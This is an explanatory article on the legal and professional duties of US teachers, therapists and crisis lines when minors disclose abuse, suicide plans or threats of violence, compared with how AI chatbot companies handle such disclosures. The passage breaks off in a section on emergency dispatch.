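# Duties to Warn and to Report When Minors Confide in AI Chatbots

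## What changes when a child confides in a chatbot instead of an adult?

In the United States, the law requires certain adults to act when a child tells them about serious danger. Teachers, doctors and therapists must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. In most states, a therapist whose patient threatens to kill a particular person must also take steps to protect that person. Children now confide the same things to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, which answer in ordinary language at any hour. The companies that run these chatbots mostly decide for themselves what to do when a child reveals such a danger.

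A disclosure is a statement by a minor that someone is abusing them, that they may harm themselves, or that they may harm somebody else. Three invented ones show how much the right response can vary:

- A 14-year-old writes that his stepfather beats him.
- A 15-year-old writes that she means to end her life tonight.
- A 16-year-old writes that he will attack a classmate, whom he names.

### Three separate duties

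If the 14-year-old told a teacher, child abuse law would apply. Teachers are mandated reporters, which means state law requires them to report suspected abuse or neglect. The usual threshold is reasonable suspicion, which requires neither proof nor a belief that the abuse happened. The teacher does not have to see a bruise or work out who is telling the truth. Child protective services, the state or county agency that receives such reports, investigates them.

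The 16-year-old's case raises a duty to warn or protect, which exists to protect someone outside the conversation. It comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a therapist whose patient had announced a plan to kill someone and then carried it out. The legal scholar Anat Lior writes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that the duty arises when a professional has good reason to believe that a client poses a serious danger to an identifiable person. The professional must then take reasonable steps, such as telling the intended victim or the police.

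The 15-year-old who is confiding is also the person in danger. No agency takes reports of suicidal children the way child protective services takes reports of abuse. A duty to prevent a suicide mostly comes from the care that a professional or institution already owes a particular patient or pupil. It requires reasonable care but doesn't prescribe a single act, so staying with her or getting her to a hospital might satisfy it.

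People often call both the duty to warn and the duty to report "the duty to report", which causes problems when the listener is a chatbot. A law that made chatbot companies mandated reporters of abuse would not, by itself, require anyone to act on the 15-year-old's case, and a *Tarasoff* rule for chatbots would not help the 14-year-old.

### Who could learn of it

The mildest response is a crisis referral, a message in the chat that points the user to a hotline, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, or to other human help. Nobody else learns what the child said. The referral may save the 15-year-old if she makes the call. A suicide hotline is of little use to a boy whose stepfather beats him, though a child abuse hotline might help.

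Some companies can also send a parent alert, a notice to a parent who has linked an account to the teenager's. This could be the quickest way to get an adult to the 15-year-old, but it could be the worst thing to do for the 14-year-old, because the linked parent may be the stepfather. A report in his case would naturally go to child protective services, but the agency needs his name and either an address or a school to find him.

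A police referral is a company's own decision to pass information about a user to law enforcement. It most obviously suits the 16-year-old's threat. Police or an ambulance crew could also go to the 15-year-old's home, which is an emergency dispatch without consent if she has not agreed.

Only the 16-year-old's case has an intended victim. A teacher at his school would probably know the classmate and could reach the family within minutes. A chatbot company has a name from the chat, perhaps only a first name, and no class list to check it against.

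### How many minors use chatbots, and how many confide in them

Most American minors have used a chatbot, and many start before 13, the minimum age for the most popular ones. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and media, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 67% had used a chatbot, rising from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a separate survey of 1,211 children of the same ages, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one.

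Some parents don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use them, while only about half of parents say that their teenager does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That average is more reassuring about overuse than about disclosures, since a teenager can disclose something in one sentence.

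Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for support range from about an eighth to well over half. Two of the surveys already mentioned asked about this. The other main American figures come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) and from The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of other countries.

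| Survey | Who answered | When | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21 | Nov. 2025 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of those who use AI |
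| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students | Oct. 2025–April 2026 | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 3 in 5 |
| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Reported Nov. 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. A student who was stressed and asked for help with an essay could truthfully say yes to the Jed Foundation's question. The foundation also drew its students from 21 schools and districts enrolled in its own programmes, so the sample is not nationally representative. Its figures also changed between reports. In the July preview, four in five students used some type of AI, while OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported in October that 90% had used a chatbot.

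The Common Sense Media figure leaves out children who never use AI. Counting them lowers it to roughly 32% of all 9- to 17-year-olds. McBain and colleagues included 18- to 21-year-olds, whose odds of using chatbots this way were 3.65 times those of 12- to 14-year-olds after adjustment for other characteristics, so the share among minors alone must be below 19.2%. The national samples suggest that somewhere between an eighth and a third of American minors have taken personal troubles to a chatbot. The number is probably growing, since a similar survey a year earlier found 13.1% rather than 19.2%, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the research organisation RAND's announcement of the study.

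These figures measure emotional support, which is a far wider category than disclosure. In a story that OPB republished from the public broadcaster NPR, for example, a 15-year-old boy in Texas describes being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. But there are signs that children in real trouble are over-represented among those who seek this support. In the Jed Foundation's sample, students who used AI for emotional support had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The foundation's research head, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens distress or distressed students seek out AI. The answer matters little for the question of who receives a disclosure, because either way the children with the most to disclose are more likely to be using chatbots for support.

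Some young people who confide in chatbots have few other people to confide in. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said one reason was that they had no one they trusted to confide in. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* describes a 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. About a third of those who had used AI companions had chosen to discuss important or serious matters with them instead of with real people.

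McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody they had done so. This widely quoted figure doesn't measure how many had kept the underlying problem to themselves. In the same survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have also asked a chatbot.

### How a chatbot differs from a human listener

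A therapist who ignores a child's disclosure can lose the right to practise, and a teacher can lose a job, but a chatbot has no licence and faces no comparable penalty. It also answers without training in child protection. A language model generates text by predicting likely words, and even its developers cannot know in advance exactly how it will reply to a given message. Lior points out that the employees who review troubling conversations are not clinicians either. In one respect, the lack of a licence makes it easier to tell someone else about a disclosure. Strict confidentiality rules require therapists to justify every warning to an outsider, whereas American chatbot companies work under much weaker rules, with no comprehensive federal privacy law.

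JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, attributes the problem to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, the kind that sustain a humanlike social relationship with the user. People use both for companionship, and the underlying technology is the same. The distinction still matters legally because many state laws impose duties only on the operator of a companion chatbot, meaning the company that offers it to the public.

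#### Age and identity

A teacher knows roughly how old a pupil is and usually where the pupil lives, but a chatbot company may know neither. The company can ask for a birth date, estimate age from behaviour, or demand an identity document. JCOTS calls all of these age assurance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places users in a version for teenagers if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system bases its estimate on the age of the account, when the person is active, what they talk about and what age they have stated.

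A chatbot service can miss plain evidence of a user's age. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers registered accounts as adults and then wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, yet over many days of testing the accounts never switched to the teenage version. If the 15-year-old typed a false birth year when she signed up, the company would have her recorded as an adult, quite possibly with no linked parent to alert. The company could also mistake an adult for a child, since an adult might type the 14-year-old's exact sentence as dialogue for a short story.

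#### Scale

A therapist has dozens of patients, while ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. McBain and colleagues estimate that 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have sought mental health advice from chatbots, 43% of them at least monthly. At one conversation a month each, those 3.5 million or so regular users would have roughly 42 million conversations a year.

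No company could have trained staff read every message as it arrives, so software has to do the first sorting. A classifier scores messages for signs of danger and flags those above a set threshold for further action. Every classifier flags some messages where there is no real danger, and at this volume even a small error rate produces a great many of these false positives. While a school counsellor who misjudges one pupil makes one mistake, a badly set threshold repeats the same mistake across every account.

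#### The transcript

A chatbot service ordinarily saves a child's exact words, whereas a teacher has only a memory of the conversation and a therapist has notes written afterwards. The saved words could reveal a good deal to an investigator or anyone else who obtained them. Children only partly understand this. When Common Sense Media asked them whether chatbots might use what they type for training, 71% correctly said yes, but only 24% were sure. Even a child who knows about training may not expect an employee, a parent or a police officer to read the chat.

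#### What the software processed and what a person read

A teacher knows what a pupil has told them, but a child can tell a chatbot something without anyone at the company knowing it. Software has to process every message to reply. A classifier may then flag the message, and the flag may trigger an automatic step, such as a crisis referral, that involves no human. An employee reads the conversation only in some cases.

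Accounts of real cases often blur these stages. Lior recounts a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a young man in Florida who killed himself in October 2025. According to the suit, Google flagged his account with its Gemini chatbot 38 times over five weeks without restricting it. It is unclear from that count how many of the flags, if any, a person looked at. In another case, OpenAI flagged an 18-year-old's ChatGPT conversations and suspended her account, but reportedly did not notify the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

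Both users were adults, but the same gap would arise with a minor, and professional duties depend on what somebody knows or has reason to suspect. Lior would impose a duty to warn only after a system has flagged a case and people have reviewed it, so the timing of the review could be decisive. If the 16-year-old typed his threat at eleven at night and no employee opened the flagged chat until morning, the company would have had the threat for hours before anyone there knew about it.

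## What must therapists and teachers do when a child discloses danger?

If the 14-year-old told a teacher in California that his stepfather beats him, the teacher would have to call the authorities as soon as practicable, and failing to do so would be a crime. The rules for a suicidal pupil or a threat against a classmate come largely from court decisions, vary more between states and leave more to the professional's judgement.

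### Reporting suspected abuse

State law creates the duty to report abuse, but Congress pushed states to adopt it by attaching conditions to a child protection grant. To receive the grant under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), a state must certify that it requires certain people to report. It must also protect people who report in good faith from civil and criminal liability, and have procedures for investigating reports promptly. The Administration for Children and Families' *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements* lists the reporting law and the immunity among the five conditions that require provisions in state law. Each state still decides who must report, how quickly, and what happens to those who don't.

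Most states name the professions that must report child abuse and neglect. The Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal survey of state law as of May 2023, lists 44 states that name school staff and 38 that name counsellors, therapists and other mental health professionals. Seventeen states, including every state that leaves out either group, require everybody to report. Thirteen of these also name some professions, while Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming name none.

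California law lists the people who must report suspected child abuse. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 653* (2025) added a fiftieth entry, for talent agents, managers and coaches who work with minors. Since January 2026 the list has also included school volunteers, board members and some contractors, according to the law firm AALRR's *SB 848 Amends and Expands Mandated Reporter Definition and Training Requirements*. Anyone not on the list may report suspected abuse but does not have to.

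#### What the teacher does

For the 14-year-old's teacher, the procedure in California would run as follows:

1. The teacher decides whether there is reasonable suspicion. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal summary of California's rules, gives the test: whether the facts could cause a reasonable person in a like position, drawing on their training and experience, to suspect abuse. The boy's own account would ordinarily be enough.
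2. The teacher telephones the police, the sheriff or the county welfare department, immediately or as soon as practicable. A call to the school district's own police does not count.
3. The teacher sends a written report within 36 hours, giving their name, work address, telephone number and job. The authorities must keep the teacher's identity confidential, with exceptions for prosecutors, certain other lawyers and agencies, and court orders.

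In California, telling the principal does not satisfy a teacher's duty to report. The duty belongs to the individual, and a school cannot have a policy of letting supervisors file the reports. Two teachers who know about the same abuse may agree that one will report for both, but if that teacher doesn't, the other must. The Children's Bureau found nine states in which the employee instead notifies the head of the institution, who must then make the report. By contrast, the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1127*, signed in 2026, requires mandated reporters to report immediately and in person instead of delegating the job.

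The teacher does not have to consult the boy's parents first, and a call home could warn the stepfather. Under the federal grant conditions, the child protective services worker is responsible for telling the accused person about the allegations at their first contact, while protecting the reporter's identity.

A therapist who hears the same account has the same duty, even though the boy spoke in confidence. Most states restrict professional privilege, the legal right to keep certain conversations secret, when the subject is child abuse. They most often preserve it for lawyers, and many, including California, preserve it for clergy hearing confession. Federal health privacy law permits clinicians to report abuse to the authorities without a parent's consent.

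#### Immunity and penalties

Reporting is legally much safer for the professional than staying silent. All states offer some form of immunity for good-faith reports. In California, someone who makes a mistaken report faces no civil or criminal liability unless it can be proven that the report was false and that the person knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Immunity for Persons Who Report Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023).

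Failing to report is a misdemeanour in California, punishable by up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. If the failure is wilful and the abuse leads to death or great bodily injury, the maximum rises to a year and $5,000, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting* (2019). Florida makes failure to report a felony for school staff and certain other professionals. Jacksonville Today's *Legal changes will ease prosecution of people who fail to report* (2026) describes a change to the time limit that will make such cases easier to prosecute. These penalties give an uncertain teacher a strong reason to report, although a mistaken report can harm a family.

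#### Reporting outside work

The difference between a reporting duty on listed professionals and one on everyone is clearest outside working hours. A California teacher who sees a neighbour beat a child on a Saturday may report it but need not, because the duty covers only what people learn in their professional role. In Texas, where everyone must report, the teacher would have to. Professionals there now have 24 hours to report, down from 48, and cannot delegate the task, according to the law firm Carrington Coleman's *Texas Legislature Tweaks Timing to Report Suspected Child Abuse or Neglect*.

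Colorado has moved towards California's position. A state appeals court ruled in 2019 that mandated reporters had to report even what they learned outside work, but a later change in the law removed that obligation, according to CPR News (2025). Jessica Dotter, a specialist with the state's district attorneys, told CPR News that teachers should also consider whether they are seeing neglect or poverty. This takes more thought than reporting every doubt, and teachers face a penalty only for reporting too little.

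### Threats against other people

The duty to warn or protect grew out of a killing in 1969. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, arguing that the clinicians and the police should have warned the family or confined Poddar.

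People generally have no duty to control what someone else does, or to warn those whom that person endangers, as the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) explains. An exception applies to anyone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the foreseeable victim. The California Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court had described a narrower duty to warn in its first decision, in 1974, and broadened it when it reheard the case.

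#### The identifiable victim

The court limited the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. A juvenile offender in county custody had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a small boy. The court ruled that the county had no duty to warn local families because he had not threatened any identifiable child.

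California's legislature wrote a similar limit into its 1985 statute on therapists. A therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The 16-year-old who names his classmate clearly meets the requirement of an identifiable victim. If he had threatened to attack "someone at school", his therapist might not have been liable, even though more people could have been in danger.

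A threat can trigger the therapist's duty even if the therapist hears about it from someone other than the patient. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a patient's father had told the therapist about his son's threat. A California appeals court ruled that the trial judge had read the statute too narrowly by counting only what came from "the patient himself". By the same reasoning, a mother's call to her son's therapist about a threat he made could trigger the duty.

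#### From "warn and protect" to "protect"

The 1985 statute also provided that therapists met their duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a psychiatry and law journal, says legislators intended this as one way to meet the duty, not the only way. The law nevertheless moved for a time towards a strict duty to warn, under which a therapist who had put a dangerous patient in hospital could have been liable for not also telling the victim and the police. An amendment in 2006 again allowed therapists to meet the duty by taking other reasonable steps.

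A further amendment, in force since 2013, changed the words "warn and protect" to "protect". The statute provides that only the name of the duty changed, although the legislature's summary described the bill as "removing any duty to warn". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to reach both the victim and the police still gets immunity. One who chooses another course may have to persuade a court that it was reasonable.

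California therapists must still identify the patient to local police within 24 hours of a serious threat of violence. *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, from the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT), describes this as a separate duty. The rule exists mainly to keep guns away from the patient.

#### Other states and other professions

Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to break confidentiality without requiring it, and four that recognise no such duty. Ten states base their rule on court decisions instead of a statute. The rules vary more than these totals show. In 2016, in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never specifically threatened. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999, in *Thapar v. Zezulka*, to require therapists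 to warn victims, though Texas law allows them to tell the police.

*Tarasoff* does not directly bind teachers, because their pupils are not patients. Their schools must still take reasonable care of the pupils they supervise, which would include the threatened classmate. Under California's Senate Bill 906, enacted in 2022, staff who regularly work with middle and high school pupils must immediately tell the police about any writing or action that creates a reasonable suspicion that a pupil is preparing to kill someone in connection with school. A boy's remark that he is going to punch a classmate would fall well short of that, and the school could deal with it through ordinary discipline.

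### Suicide risk and confidentiality

Child abuse law barely covers the 15-year-old who plans to end her life tonight. Under *Penal Code section 11166.05* (Public.Law), a California mandated reporter "may" report a child who is suffering serious emotional damage, shown by signs such as depression or aggression towards herself, but doesn't have to. A duty to report could arise later if her parents learned of the danger and refused to get her medical care, because that might be neglect.

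California's courts have also declined to treat suicide as a *Tarasoff* case. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had killed herself sued her psychiatrist for not telling them she was at risk. The appeals court refused to create a duty to warn relatives about suicide, partly because such a duty would damage the confidentiality that treatment depends on. It did accept that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is suicidal must take reasonable steps to prevent the suicide.

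Those steps depend on how close the danger is. If a patient has passing suicidal thoughts and no plan, a therapist might agree on a safety plan with her and see her again within days. A girl who says she will kill herself tonight needs someone to stay with her and probably an emergency assessment at a hospital. A therapist probably could not arrange either without telling another adult.

#### What a therapist can keep from parents

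Parents usually have a right to see their child's medical records, but many states let older minors consent to therapy on their own. In California, minors can consent from age 12 if they are mature enough. The therapist must then involve a parent unless, after consulting the minor, the therapist decides that this would be inappropriate. A 15-year-old can therefore talk about a breakup, and often about drinking or low mood, without her parents hearing the details.

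Confidentiality is different for a suicide plan, and a girl should know this before she says anything. The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026) describes how therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, including what they must do about suicidal or homicidal intent. After this warning, some teenagers will hold back what they most need to say, but a girl who goes on to describe her plan has some idea of who may hear about it.

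The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), allows clinicians to disclose information in some emergencies. A clinician who believes in good faith that someone's health or safety is under serious and imminent threat may tell a person who is reasonably able to prevent it, such as a parent, the police or the intended victim. HIPAA only permits this, so any requirement to disclose has to come from state law or from the clinician's duty of care.

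#### What a school must tell parents

The leading case on schools is *Eisel v. Board of Education*, which Maryland's highest court decided in 1991. Nicole Eisel, aged 13, told friends that she intended to kill herself. The friends told a school counsellor, and Nicole's own counsellor also found out. When the counsellors questioned Nicole, she denied it, and they told neither her parents nor the school's administrators. Nicole and another 13-year-old girl then died in a murder-suicide.

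Nicole's father sued, and the court ruled that school counsellors who are on notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. The judges gave weight to how small a burden a telephone call would have been compared with the risk of a child's death. Nicole's denial did not automatically excuse the counsellors from acting, since a suicidal child has reason to deny a plan to an adult who might stop it.

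*Eisel* binds only Maryland's courts. A federal appeals court reached a similar result under Florida law in *Wyke v. Polk County School Board* (1997), in which a 13-year-old had attempted suicide at school and nobody told his mother. New Hampshire's Supreme Court, however, declined in 2009 to hold a school district responsible for a seventh-grader's suicide. Whatever the local case law, many schools now have policies instructing staff to inform parents, and California requires public schools to adopt a suicide prevention policy. A teacher who hears the 15-year-old's disclosure would normally stay with her, fetch the counsellor or another trained colleague, and make sure that someone reaches her family.

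Student privacy law rarely prevents a school from sharing a warning of danger. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects a school's records, so it does not stop a teacher from passing on what a pupil has just said aloud. Parents of pupils under 18 have a right to see most of those records. In an emergency, a school may also share information from the records with outsiders, such as a hospital or the police, who need it to protect the pupil or somebody else.

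### When a parent may be the danger

California's rules send the professionals to different people depending on what the child has said:

| Disclosure | Therapist | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old says that his stepfather beats him | Must report to the county or the police at once, and in writing within 36 hours | Has the same duty |
| A 15-year-old says that she will end her life tonight | Must take reasonable steps to prevent it, which will usually mean telling a parent or getting emergency help | Should follow the school's suicide policy, which will usually mean staying with her and getting a parent told |
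| A 16-year-old says that he will attack a named classmate | Must protect the classmate, usually by warning him and the police, and must identify the patient to the police within 24 hours | Must alert the school, and must tell the police immediately if he seems to be preparing to kill |

The middle row applies only if her parents are safe to tell. If the 15-year-old says she wants to die because her father is abusing her, the professional has to report the abuse and respond to the emergency without delaying either. Her father is the wrong person to call. Her mother might be the right one, unless there is reason to think she would tell him or take his side. If neither parent is safe to call, the professional can turn to the hospital, the police or the child protective services worker who takes the report.

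Under HIPAA, a clinician who reasonably believes that a parent is abusing a child may refuse to treat that parent as the child's representative and so withhold the child's records from them. California's rule for school counsellors is stricter. A counsellor may tell parents what a pupil aged 12 or over has said in confidence if this is necessary to avert a clear and present danger, but must not tell them if there is reasonable cause to believe that doing so would create one. A counsellor can apply this rule by asking the pupil what would happen if their parents found out.

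### How well clinicians predict violence and suicide

All these duties rest on someone's judgement that the danger is serious, and research gives little reason to trust such judgements over the long run. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, spent six months following 357 patients from a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians had considered likely to be violent, and 357 similar patients who had not caused that concern. Of the first group, 53% went on to be violent, compared with 36% of the second. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance overall, but not for women.

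Suicide is even harder to predict because it is much rarer. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had sorted patients into higher and lower risk. Only about 5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide over an average of five years, and nearly half of all the suicides were among patients rated as lower risk. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro, Fox and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that individual risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that period.

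Psychiatrists argued in *Tarasoff* itself that they could not predict violence reliably enough to carry such a duty. The majority replied that therapists had to exercise only the reasonable skill of their profession and would not be liable for an honest and careful mistake. It added that the clinicians had concluded that Poddar was dangerous, so the dispute was over what they did next rather than their ability to predict violence.

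The same answer partly addresses the statistics. The studies mostly measured how well people could predict who would come to harm, or do harm, over months or years, and none looked separately at children who had just announced a plan for that night. A direct statement of intent may be better evidence than a risk profile, although these studies cannot show how much better. A professional can also find out more before deciding. A therapist can ask the 15-year-old whether she has chosen a method and who is at home with her, watch her face as she answers, and phone the next day to check whether the first judgement was right.

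## How do crisis lines decide when to break a caller's confidence?

Crisis lines are the closest human comparison to chatbots because their counsellors mostly talk to strangers, who may give no name and can hang up at any moment. Therapists and teachers usually know who a child is and expect to see them again. Crisis lines also work at a large scale. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US national line, received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

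Crisis lines are only partly comparable to chatbots. People who contact 988 have chosen a suicide prevention service, whereas a teenager might mention suicide to a chatbot while asking for help with homework. Crisis lines also employ or train people to talk with callers. Some use software to decide which caller to answer first, but a human counsellor then handles the conversation.

### The 988 policy, step by step

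Over 200 local centres answer 988's calls. Each needs a written policy that follows 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which sets out what a counsellor must do, in this order:

1. The counsellor asks everyone about suicide, whatever the call is about. One required question covers thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and the other covers any self-harm that day. If the caller has had such thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it and anything that might hold them back.
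2. If the caller is at imminent risk, the counsellor tries to involve them in keeping themselves safe.
3. Together they look for the least invasive step that would work. A relative might stay the night or drive the caller to hospital, or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers might visit.
4. If the caller still cannot or will not take steps to stay safe, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services, with or without consent.

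The 988 Lifeline's companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines imminent risk as a counsellor's belief that the person will probably kill or seriously harm themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. A caller who only says "I want to die" would not meet this definition, because counsellors following the guide look for intent and capability as well as desire. The guide recommends asking about suicide within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation.

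A supervisor must be available at all hours to help with these decisions, and ideally approves an emergency dispatch before the counsellor requests it. Supervisors must also review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive could have worked. The centre must check whether the emergency crew reached the person.

The first national policy on imminent risk followed evidence that counsellors were doing too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study by Mishara and colleagues, who monitored calls to 13 crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Emergency services went out in only six of 33 suicide attempts in progress. In 2012, the year the network finished adopting its policy, Gould and colleagues found that emergency services went out in about three quarters of such cases. The studies are not strictly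 comparable, because researchers listened to the earlier calls, while counsellors filled in forms about the later ones.

### How often counsellors send emergency services

Drapeau is research director at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988. His largest dataset covers nearly two million calls between 2019 and 2023, 2.0% of which led to a dispatch. Counsellors sent help without consent in 16,402 cases, about 0.8% of all calls, and with consent almost equally often. In most of the remaining dispatches, the crew could not find the person, and the records do not show whether the caller had agreed.

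Roughly a quarter of the calls that counsellors rated as imminent risk led to a dispatch with the caller's consent, and another quarter led to a dispatch without it. These shares are approximate because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately. The figures cover only centres that reported their data, and many of the calls predate 988. There is also no dependable rate for minors. In another of Drapeau's datasets, the caller's age was unknown in about half the cases.

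Dispatch rates vary widely between centres. In a 2007 sample from four of them, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The network concluded that centres differed substantially in how they defined or handled imminent risk, though some may also have had more callers in acute danger.

Counsellors are also more likely to involve emergency services when somebody else calls about the person in danger. Gould and colleagues found that counsellors did so in 58% of these calls when the risk was imminent, and that they were more likely to do so when it was unclear whether an attempt was under way. If the 15-year-old's friend rang 988 about her, the counsellor would have to try to reach her directly, but might have to decide without hearing from her.

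### How other lines differ

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages, has a policy close to 988's. According to its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involve some suicidal thoughts, but only 3% involve imminent risk, which the charity defines as suicidal thoughts with a plan, the means and an immediate timeframe. Counsellors calm 69% of those texters during the conversation, and 99% of all conversations end without a dispatch.

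The Trevor Project, which serves LGBTQ+ young people in the United States, uses a similar test. Its *Terms of Service* provide for alerting the police, state authorities or emergency services when a young person has suicidal desire, a plan, the means and an imminent timeline. Counsellors will not tell parents what a young person has said unless the law requires it. This protects callers whose parents would react badly to learning their sexuality or gender identity, although the arrival of an ambulance could still lead parents to ask difficult questions.

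Childline, the British line for people up to 19, keeps confidential some disclosures that a California teacher would have to report. The exceptions in Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* include danger to anyone's life, serious harm to another person, and abuse by someone in a position of trust who could hurt other children, such as a teacher. Abuse at home is an exception only if it threatens the child's life or affects another child who cannot speak up. Counsellors try to discuss any referral with the child first. They might contact an ambulance service, the police or a social worker, but in its *Ask Sam letter*, Childline promises a child that counsellors will never tell parents or carers.

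Suicidal thoughts accounted for 70% of all Childline referrals to outside authorities, according to *Childline delivering over 50 suicide counselling sessions a day* from the NSPCC, the charity that runs the line. Childline held almost 19,000 sessions about suicidal thoughts and feelings in a year, and counsellors judged 20% of these to involve an actively suicidal child.

Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line run by and for trans people, will not send emergency services to a suicidal caller who has not asked for them. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* gives only three reasons for calling the authorities: the caller asks, someone else faces a credible threat, or child abuse law requires it.

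### Abuse reports and anonymous callers

In states that require everyone to report abuse, crisis line volunteers are mandated reporters. Elsewhere, they are mandated reporters only if the state's list of reporters covers them. A counsellor may also live in a different state from the child. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) warns texters that the organisation must report some abuse and may ask for the child's name, date of birth and address. The texter can refuse to give these details.

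Counsellors often make that choice explicit. *I'm here to listen and want you to know* (Cash, Murfree and Schwab-Reese, 2020) analysed 244 text conversations in which a young person's disclosure led to a report to child protective services. In many of them, the counsellor checked that the young person understood mandatory reporting and encouraged them to consider what would happen if they shared identifying details. Because the study included only conversations that ended in a report, it cannot show how many young people then decided not to share those details.

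A child who gives no name may still be traceable. Crisis Text Line may automatically receive a texter's phone number and mobile provider, or an IP address and internet provider. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so someone would have to get the provider to match it to a customer. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, 988 counsellors cannot see a caller's exact location, but in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to find it. This takes time and sometimes fails. In Drapeau's largest dataset, the number of cases in which crews failed to find the person was about 8% of the number of imminent-risk calls.

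### Does dispatch save callers or drive them away?

Supporters of sending emergency responders without a caller's consent point first to callers who have already attempted suicide. They may need medical care within minutes and may soon be unable to ask for it. Drapeau gave this reason when he told CBS News that he doubted 988 could abolish all involuntary interventions.

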